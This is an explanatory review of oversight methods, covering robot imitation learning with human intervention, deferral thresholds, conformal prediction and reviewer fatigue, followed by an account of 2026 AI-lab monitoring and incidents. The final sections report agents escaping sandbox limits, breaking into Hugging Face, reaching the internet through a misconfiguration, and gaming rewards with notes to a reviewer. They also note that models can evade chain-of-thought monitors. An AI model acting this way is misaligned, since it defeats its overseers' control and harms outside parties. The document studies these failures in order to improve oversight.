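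That conclusion is a little generous, because the comparison with HG-DAgger does not isolate the value of good timing. ThriftyDAgger called the supervisor less often, but its strict rule for returning control kept the supervisor driving for about 49 actions per call, compared with 14 for HG-DAgger. The learner received more than twice as many corrections during training, and more examples would help any imitation learner. The amount of data can't explain everything, since the version without novelty collected about 50% more corrections than HG-DAgger and did worse. Compared with SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger saves the supervisor time only if getting to the controls and back takes longer than about ten actions.

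The group then had a surgical robot lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided by camera images. Copying alone never succeeded in 15 attempts. HG-DAgger succeeded 10 times and ThriftyDAgger 12 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a supervisor on call, both succeeded every time. The two methods had about the same number of interventions and human actions.

The best evidence for machine-gating comes from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the peg task. They played a card-matching game between requests for help under the machine-gated methods, but had no game and watched all three robots under HG-DAgger.

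| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Mean robot idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no game | not measured |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and the people found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. This time the supervisors performed fewer actions than under any other method, so extra work cannot explain the result. Participants reported more frustration and mental load with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Ten people is a small sample, but the gap in completed tasks is large, and one would expect such a gap when one person supervises several robots.

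### Learning when a person would step in

A threshold on uncertainty can still miss moments when a sensible supervisor would step in, or trigger a request for help when none is needed. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of each from a driving simulator. In the first, the car ahead suddenly turns right. An expert would take over, but the spread of proposed actions stays below the threshold, so the system does not request help. In the second, a learner that has become proficient enters a curve it can handle, and the system requests help anyway. Cai and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold cannot adapt to a learner whose competence is changing.

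Their alternative, AIM, learns a score that should be high wherever the supervisor would want to intervene. For the first one or two runs, the supervisor watches and steps in as under HG-DAgger. From the recorded corrections, a network learns to give a score of −1 to the supervisor's action and +1 to the learner's action if the two differ by more than a set amount. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions get a +1, and the scores fall. Another training term passes high scores back to the steps that lead up to a disagreement, so the system can call the supervisor before the mistake. Without this term, the success rate in the driving test fell from 82% to 57%.

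Each method in that test could use 2,000 steps of the expert's time, and for HG-DAgger this included steps when the expert only watched. AIM reached 82%, close to the expert's 84%, while HG-DAgger reached 61%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. In a grid world with doors to open, AIM reached 63% with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

AIM's improvement probably owes less to its adaptive threshold than its name suggests. AIM sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of recent scores, but ThriftyDAgger also recomputes its thresholds as it runs. In the driving test, AIM handed over a slightly larger share of steps than ThriftyDAgger, 24% against 21%. It got more out of the same expert time because it requested help near traffic cones and roadblocks, while ThriftyDAgger also requested help on straight stretches of road.

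However, the expert in this test was a trained network rather than a person. In the opening runs, it stepped in whenever its action differed from the learner's by more than a set amount. AIM trains its score on the same rule, so the test shows that AIM can recover a rule of the kind it assumes. Real drivers also take over because they are nervous or because a passenger has shouted, and they leave many differences uncorrected. Hoque and colleagues' objection to disagreement as a trigger applies here too, since the score treats a harmless detour through open space like a dangerous one.

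### Stepping in when progress stalls

In reinforcement learning on real robots, people spend much of their time rescuing a learner that is in no danger and is simply getting nowhere. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, build a trigger for this case. A network estimates the value V of the current situation, on a scale from 0 for no progress to 1 for a finished task. The software then adds up how far recent gains have fallen short of an expected gain ε per step:

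R = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ × (ε − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and γ, a number below 1, gives older steps less weight. If we ignore γ and set ε to 0.02, three steps without progress at V = 0.3 give 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042, while the same stall at V = 0.9 gives 0.006. A single bad step has little effect, which matters because a robot often has to let go and grip again before making progress.

When R is high enough, the software usually tries to recover without calling a person. It searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation, picks a good state that followed, and uses a second learned policy to steer the robot towards it. A person remains available for problems this cannot fix.

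Deng and colleagues tested the system on five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. Average success was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, in which a person makes the corrections. Human control fell from 34.3% of training steps to 14.6%. On two of the tasks, they also had the system react to momentary drops in value instead of the trend, and success fell from 95% to 85%. With 20 test runs per task, this is modest evidence for using the trend. They acknowledge that a badly calibrated value estimate can trigger recovery too early or too late.

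Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) criticize UniIntervene for learning its trigger in advance and then keeping it fixed while the robot improves. In its successor, *UniIntervene++*, a scheduler learns during training which of three controllers should act: the learner, a routine that steers back to a successful demonstration, or a program that strings together prepared movements such as "open the gripper". The scheduler loses some reward each time it uses either of the last two. Their help could also hide how capable the learner has become, so the software occasionally tests the learner by withholding all help for a stretch of steps. If the learner makes enough progress and stays near the demonstrated path in several tests in a row, the next test is longer.

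Success averaged 89.67% over five tasks, compared with 83.67% for both UniIntervene and HIL-SERL. People controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 18.84% for UniIntervene and 54.03% for HIL-SERL. On a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate when tested alone rose from zero to 88%.

The 0.77% is easy to misread because helpers controlled 56% of all training steps, and nearly all of that help came from software. Without the program of prepared movements, success was zero on the two tasks that Lin and colleagues checked. Some of the human labour has moved to an earlier stage, where somebody has to prepare those movements and provide the demonstration. Learned timing did help, with success rates of 88% and 85% on those two tasks, compared with 75% and 80% for a scheduler that chose among the same controllers at fixed odds.

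### Asking when help will help

An alert is wasted if the person who answers it cannot help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train an alert policy to account for this. The policy learned from 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like surroundings, in which operators set waypoints for an exploring robot. The network decides whether to send an alert. It also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would add. Training rewards exploring new ground and penalises alerts that lead to no new exploration.

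Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, while also checking photographs of objects the robot had detected. One session had no alerts. Another used a fixed rule that sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The third used the learned alerts. The robot's navigation software was not learning during these missions, and the alert policy was already fixed, so the results concern the timing of alerts in ordinary automation.

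| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Fewer alerts led to more exploration and less work. Differences in trust could have been due to chance, and participants rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful, so they largely missed an improvement that was clear in the measurements. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people find a fixed rule easy to understand because it fires when the robot has visibly stopped.

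The learned policy sends most alerts when the robot is unlikely to manage alone and a person is likely to succeed. This suits exploration, where a failed rescue wastes time, but it would work less well as a safety alarm. The robot would send fewer alerts when it was in trouble that operators had seldom been able to fix, even though that may be when someone should switch it off.

### Confident mistakes

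A learner that is confidently wrong raises none of these alarms. If all five networks in the ring example propose a movement of 6 mm where 2 mm is right, their variance is zero and the state counts as familiar. They learned from the same demonstrations, so a gap in those demonstrations can mislead all five in the same way. A network that predicts disagreement or failure can also miss cases, as the Blocker in *Trial without Error* did when the Road Runner learner died in a new place.

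Another problem with risk estimates is that they depend on someone's definition of success. If the researchers in the Road Runner experiment had measured risk as the chance of a poor score, the estimated risk would have fallen as the learner got better at dying to gain points.

Retraining corrects some of these errors. In SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger, an overlooked danger yields no training example. ThriftyDAgger, however, also trains its risk estimate on the steps the robot takes by itself, and a run that ends in failure raises the estimated risk of the states that led there. This corrects the estimate when the robot drops the ring. But if the robot scratches the table on its way to the peg and still threads the ring, the run counts as a success, and the software will rate the same route as safer next time.

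## Setting the threshold: costs, guarantees and limited reviewer time

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from a budget for the supervisor's time, so with the same budget, a robot that folds towels would call the supervisor as often as one that handles knives. Another way to set a threshold is to compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of a review.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a learner proposes an action that will cause harm with probability p, and the harm would cost L. Letting the action go ahead costs p × L on average. A review costs c, which is mostly the reviewer's time, and the reviewer catches a harmful action with probability r. The average cost with a review is therefore c + p × (1 − r) × L, and the review is worth having if

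c + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × L × r > c

With L = 500, r = 0.8 and c = 5, a review pays for itself when p is above 5 / (500 × 0.8) = 1.25%.

The threshold rises as reviewers get worse, from 2.5% at r = 0.4 to 10% at r = 0.1, and at r = 0.01 no case is worth a review. Reviewers are called less often when they miss more because the rule only compares a review with letting the action go ahead. If r is low and L is large, it may be better to block the action without a review.

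Reviewers also block harmless actions. If they do so with probability f and each mistaken block costs B, the right-hand side becomes c + (1 − p) × f × B. With f = 0.02 and B = 50, the threshold rises from 1.25% to about 1.5%. B can be larger for a system that is still learning, because a mistaken block may enter the training data as a correction.

The hard part is finding p, because a score such as a variance of 3.0 across five networks is not a probability. Engineers can convert the score to a probability by grouping past cases with similar scores. If 30 of the 1,000 cases with scores between 2.5 and 3.5 were harmful, they would assign p = 3% to a new case in that range. The conversion may stop being accurate after the next policy update.

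### Rejecting a case and handing it over

C. K. Chow derived an early form of this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input, which he called rejecting it. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and t for a rejection, the system should reject an input when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds t. This is the rule above with L = 1, c = t and r = 1, since Chow did not account for mistakes by whoever handles the rejected case.

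Research on learning to defer includes those mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained the classifier and the decision to hand over together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a procedure that needs only samples of the expert's decisions. In the usual set-up, as *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes it, "defer" is one more label the system can choose, and choosing it costs

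α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β

Here α corresponds to L, β to c, and the expert's error rate to 1 − r.

Suppose a classifier has 70% confidence on blurred images, which the expert gets right 60% of the time, and 90% confidence on sharp images, which the expert gets right 99% of the time. Under Chow's rule, the classifier would hand over the blurred images first. A system that has learned where the expert is accurate keeps the blurred images and hands over the sharp ones if the gain in accuracy justifies the expert's time. Joint training also lets the classifier concentrate on the cases it will keep.

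Training these methods takes many expert decisions, although *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that it can work with substantially fewer. A bigger problem for supervising a learner is that these methods fit the handover rule to a fixed set of labelled cases, as Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues point out in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026). If later training changes the classifier, the handover rule still reflects the weaknesses of the earlier version.

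### How KnowNo uses past cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set a threshold even when nobody knows how good the score is, provided that people have labelled some past cases. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use it in KnowNo, a system for robots whose next step is planned by a language model. It works as follows:

1. Given an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", the language model proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
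2. People label the correct option in N calibration cases. Each case gets an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. The designers choose an acceptable failure rate ε. The software sorts the error scores from low to high and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
4. In a new case, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

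With 400 calibration cases and ε = 15%, q is the 341st-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, every option with a probability of at least 0.3 stays. A robot that gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal one keeps both options, so it has to ask. If it gives 0.90 to the plastic bowl, only that option stays and the robot can go ahead.

The guarantee comes from ranking the error scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of being among the first 341, in which case the correct option stays in the set. In practice, Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more strictly, so that they can be 99% confident that the guarantee holds for the particular 400 cases they collected.

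The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, the system still reached its target. But it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used PaLM-2L, the better model.

In one test, a real robot sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. With KnowNo, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, while a simpler method with the same planning success asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. Across their experiments, Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than such simpler methods. However, the instructions in the food-sorting test were ambiguous enough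 that the robot still needed someone nearby almost all the time.

The guarantee holds on average over many cases, not for each one. It also treats all failures alike, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as choosing the wrong doughnut. The expected-cost rule can weight these failures differently through L, but it needs a trustworthy p. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always helps correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

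### When the policy keeps changing

The rank argument fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose further training makes the planner overconfident, so that the correct option falls below the 0.3 cut-off in 25% of cases. The robot will then fail 25% of the time. It may also ask for help less often, which reviewers could mistake for progress.

KnowNo does handle one kind of dependence between cases. In longer tasks, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the software scores each whole sequence by its least confident correct step. But the planner stays fixed. Labelling 400 new cases after every update would restore the guarantee, but the labelling takes 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and about four for longer ones. Cursor produces a new checkpoint every five hours, so labelling at that pace would take up much of each cycle.

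One alternative is to add a safety margin after each update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) does this for a robot that moves among others who react to it:

new margin = old margin + β × size of the policy change

β limits how strongly the others can react. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise adds an offset to the old threshold after each update. Somebody has to know a valid limit in advance, and a large update may call for a margin so wide that the robot can hardly move.

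Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, reweight old cases instead. They start from a safe policy whose rate of harm is already acceptable. If that policy took some action 2% of the time and the new policy would take it 10% of the time, each old record of the action counts five times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. The software also caps this ratio, which limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one. With a cap of 3, the new policy could take the action about 6% of the time, before a final rescaling. The software starts with the most cautious cap and raises it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the unseen next case, would exceed the limit people have set.

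In one test, a small language model repeatedly retrained itself to design sequences for an artificial problem modelled on biomolecule design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon breaking the problem's rules. With a moderate cap, which still allowed a violation rate of over 60%, it found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A cap that loose is acceptable in a computer search but would be useless for a car. The method also depends on incoming tasks staying similar, and it has few records to reweight for actions the safe policy rarely took.

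Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, make no assumption about how cases change. An agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default such as deferring to someone. Several overseers score each action, and the software picks the one with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × (total difference between the overseers' scores for this action and for the default)

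A higher λ makes the agent more cautious. After each action the software observes the loss, which is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm in the simplest case, and updates

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the target rate of harm. With η = 0.3 and α = 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, and one in 20 is the target rate. Provided that the default is harmless and a high enough λ always selects it, the average loss ends up at or below α, however the cases change.

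Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. A coding agent offered three patches for each problem, and half the time the most thorough one had a deliberate security hole. Ten overseers, all smaller language models, reviewed each patch. With a 5% target, the software chose a patch with a hole on 5.0% of the problems, compared with 55% when it ignored the overseers. But it solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% when it always chose the default patch, so oversight removed nearly all the benefit of the stronger patches.

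The researchers also knew where every hole was in the experiment, an advantage that real supervision lacks. In ordinary use, the controller counts unnoticed harm as a harmless action and lowers λ. If checks detect 80% of harm, a controller that holds the observed rate at 5% allows a true rate of 6.25%. Overman and Bayati allow for random errors and delays in the feedback. The method becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, and they say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

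### More flags than readings

In the running example, a monitor flagged 10,000 transcripts and 20% of them were harmful. With L = 500 and r = 0.8, reading a flagged transcript is worth 0.2 × 500 × 0.8 = 80 on average, 16 times its cost of 5. Reading an unflagged one is worth only about 0.2. Under the rule, the experts should read every flagged transcript, but they have time for only 1,000.

They could rank the flags by p × L × r and read the top 1,000, which amounts to raising the threshold until only 1,000 pass. If the lowest-ranked transcript they read has p = 0.6, reading it is worth 240. That becomes the effective minimum, since reading any other case has to be worth more than 240 to replace it.

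A thousand flags picked at random would contain about 200 harmful transcripts, of which the reviewers would catch 160. If the reviewers instead read the top-ranked thousand and 70% of those are harmful, they would catch 560. When reading times differ, the ranking should use value per minute. A transcript worth 120 that takes five minutes should come before one worth 250 that takes 20.

Engineers still have to decide what to do with the other 9,000 flagged transcripts. They could remove them all from the training data unread, losing at most 8,000 harmless transcripts out of a million. But Cursor's engineers found that discarding bad examples can also remove the penalty that would have discouraged the bad behavior.

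When cases arrive one at a time, the threshold has to depend on the length of the queue. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, a language model answers questions and can refer them to experts. It should refer a question if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of the extra waiting that the question causes. Suppose a wrong answer costs L = 500, a review costs c = 5, each waiting case costs 1 per round, and the experts finish a case in half of the rounds. A case then waits two rounds on average if it joins an empty queue and 20 if it joins behind nine others. With experts who are always right, as the model assumes, the threshold rises from 7/500 = 1.4% for the empty queue to 25/500 = 5% for the longer one.

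The system also has to estimate how reliable the language model is, using only the answers it refers to reviewers. If the first three answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a simple estimate puts the accuracy at 100%. The system then stops referring such answers, so the estimate is never corrected. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower bound on accuracy. In a run of 50,000 questions, their formula gives a bound of about 1% after three correct answers out of three and about 96% after 300 out of 300, so the system refers many answers at first and fewer as evidence builds up. However, the language model does not change, so old reviews stay valid, which would not be the case for a model that was still learning.

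### Reviewers who tire

So far r has been a fixed number, but it may fall as people review more cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a guard that either lets a coding agent's action through or escalates it to a reviewer. The assumed reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 80% of dangerous actions by the 35th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied the formula to 125 coding actions he had labelled himself, with risk scores from fixed rules and a language model.

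| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation, not from measurements of people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and he says the main result, that escalating everything is worse than escalating less, follows directly from that assumption. To measure disagreement about risk, he used a language model playing three personas instead of human reviewers. The simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue, so a break or a second reviewer would change the numbers. Two thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, a far higher share than a real reviewer would see.

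The simulation is still useful because it shows a cost missing from the basic rule. Suppose one more review lowers r by 0.02 for each of the next ten cases, each with p = 0.2 and L = 500. The expected extra loss is 10 × 0.2 × 500 × 0.02 = 20. This raises the total cost of the review from 5 to 25 and the threshold from 1.25% to 6.25%.

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalated 26% of routine actions blocked the malicious one until there were about 100 harmless ones.

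### An agent that learns when to ask

Agents can also learn when to ask for human oversight. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this by extending the off-switch game, an earlier model of whether a machine would let a person switch it off. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone ("play") or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

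In the main version, both players receive the same reward. They lose a large amount for an unsafe action and a little each time the agent asks or the human oversees. In a small grid world, the penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If we ignore any loss from detours and assume that a correction always works, the expected-cost rule puts the threshold at 0.2 / 50 = 0.4%. The researchers added the lava after training the agent, which walked straight through it under its original policy. Once both players had learned when to ask and oversee, the agent reached the goal without touching lava and asked for help in about 28% of steps.

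In a second test, the agent used simulated tools such as email and smart locks. It asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. The "human" was another language model, trained alongside the agent, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people for future work. The agent was also trained in a setting where risky choices reliably led to penalties, whereas a new kind of harm would have no penalty attached.

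Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human cannot lose as a result. The proof needs two assumptions about the game between them. First, a single shared quantity must track what either player gains by changing strategy. Second, apart from that shared quantity, the human must not benefit from being asked more often. Both assumptions hold automatically when the players have the same reward, but the theorem then adds little to the fact that two players with one goal don't work against each other. Overman and Bayati also show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the rewards diverge. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a version in which each player knows something the other doesn't, and the agent learns about the human's preferences mainly from overrides.

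In Overman and Bayati's game, the agent learns only when to ask, and its underlying policy stays frozen. If further training changed that policy, the agent could start making dangerous choices at points where it had learned not to ask. The human would have no way to stop those choices, even by choosing to oversee at every such point.

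## How AI companies monitor and stop large training runs

Companies that train the most capable models can't have a person approve every action or rely on the model to request review. Instead, software monitors the run and alerts staff, who decide whether to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted work on their models more than once in 2026. At both companies, staff had reviewed and dismissed alerts from the monitors.

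### Software first, then people

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of events, including the model's tool calls and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

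Filtering transcripts in stages keeps the workload manageable. Suppose a run produces 1,000,000 transcripts a day and the classifiers flag 1% of them. At 30 minutes each, staff would need 5,000 hours to review the 10,000 flagged transcripts. If the automated investigators dismiss 99% of the flags, staff get 100 alerts and need 50 hours. The drawback is that both stages have to catch a harmful transcript before it reaches staff. If each stage passes on 90% of the harmful transcripts it receives, only 81% reach staff.

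OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

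Full coverage by software doesn't reveal how much people read. Neither OpenAI's August post nor Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the number of alerts, the share that are false alarms, or the number of transcripts that staff read. Without these figures, outsiders can't work out the precision of either company's monitors, let alone how much they miss. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, OpenAI also reports that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, such as when testers instructed them to.

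Anthropic's post describes people stepping in at an earlier stage. The company reviews its training environments, each of which combines a task with its tools and scoring. Software checks all environments before and during training runs, and a person makes the decision on any it flags. One broken environment can produce many bad transcripts, so rejecting it should take far less work than reading them one by one. Anthropic was less thorough with evaluations. It monitored some high-risk ones in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

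At OpenAI, the staff who receive a page may end the experiment themselves. In August the company was also building a fallback that would terminate an evaluation if nobody answered. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body above the on-call staff, makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, reports that Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that Google DeepMind has several internal councils. Committees like these can decide whether a project should go ahead, but they are too slow for decisions that must be made within half an hour.

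### The model that kept trying

The first pause of the year that OpenAI described in detail involved a model in limited internal use, not one in training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Staff saw it do things that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour looking for a way around its restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In other cases, each step looked acceptable but together they led to something nobody would have approved, so a monitor that judged single actions was of limited use.

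OpenAI withdrew access to the model but doesn't say how long the misbehaviour had gone on by then. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access.

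OpenAI gives no counts for this test, and it judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine. The command failed only because it timed out, so "low severity" seems too mild a rating. A replay also tests a monitor only on failures its designers already know about. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access returned. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company.

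### The Hugging Face incident

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The timeline below combines two OpenAI publications, its August technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

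| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
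| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal software service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and made repairs |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
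| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's own investigation | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym entirely |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July stopped all training of the main model and its derivatives |

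The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is fair, because the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The people who responded to the alert correctly identified its source but let the evaluation continue. In July their colleagues treated the takeover as a fault in one service and repaired that service. The agents' behaviour stayed the same, and the agents were back on the internet a day after the evaluations resumed. The monitoring therefore worked better than the response, although the alert that led to the attack's discovery came eight days after the attack began.

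These were evaluations, so the agents were not learning from the attack as it happened. But OpenAI traced some of the habits behind it to earlier training, though only in retrospect. When it reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply, so a trigger based on the overall rate would not have fired. It also found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during training, which reinforced them.

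ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that cannot solve a task honestly and never gives up will look for another way, so the unsolved tasks were a warning sign, and they would have been easy to list.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its review tools. An earlier page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the evaluation, which they did not do on 27 June.

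There is little outside evidence about that decision. OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems, but asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came before that period.

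### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In a post on 18 August, it attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

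During the two weeks, engineers strengthened and attacked their own research environments and extended the monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Neither post gives a test result that was required before the large run could restart.

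The next stop came less than a month later, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and sent a query to a public chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused training of its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had cut its training environments off from the internet and set teams of agents to break out of them, and it fixed the flaws they found before restarting. It described this work three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Reuters did not report who noticed the September breach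 or how long it took them.

Offline training is the most concrete change to come out of the year's pauses, and it's easier to check than a claim about a model's character. But in a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

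### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and pause

In February, while Anthropic was training a model called Mythos Preview, staff noticed that it was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments that had led to it.

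By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards the model could get by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a new review before it could be used in another run.

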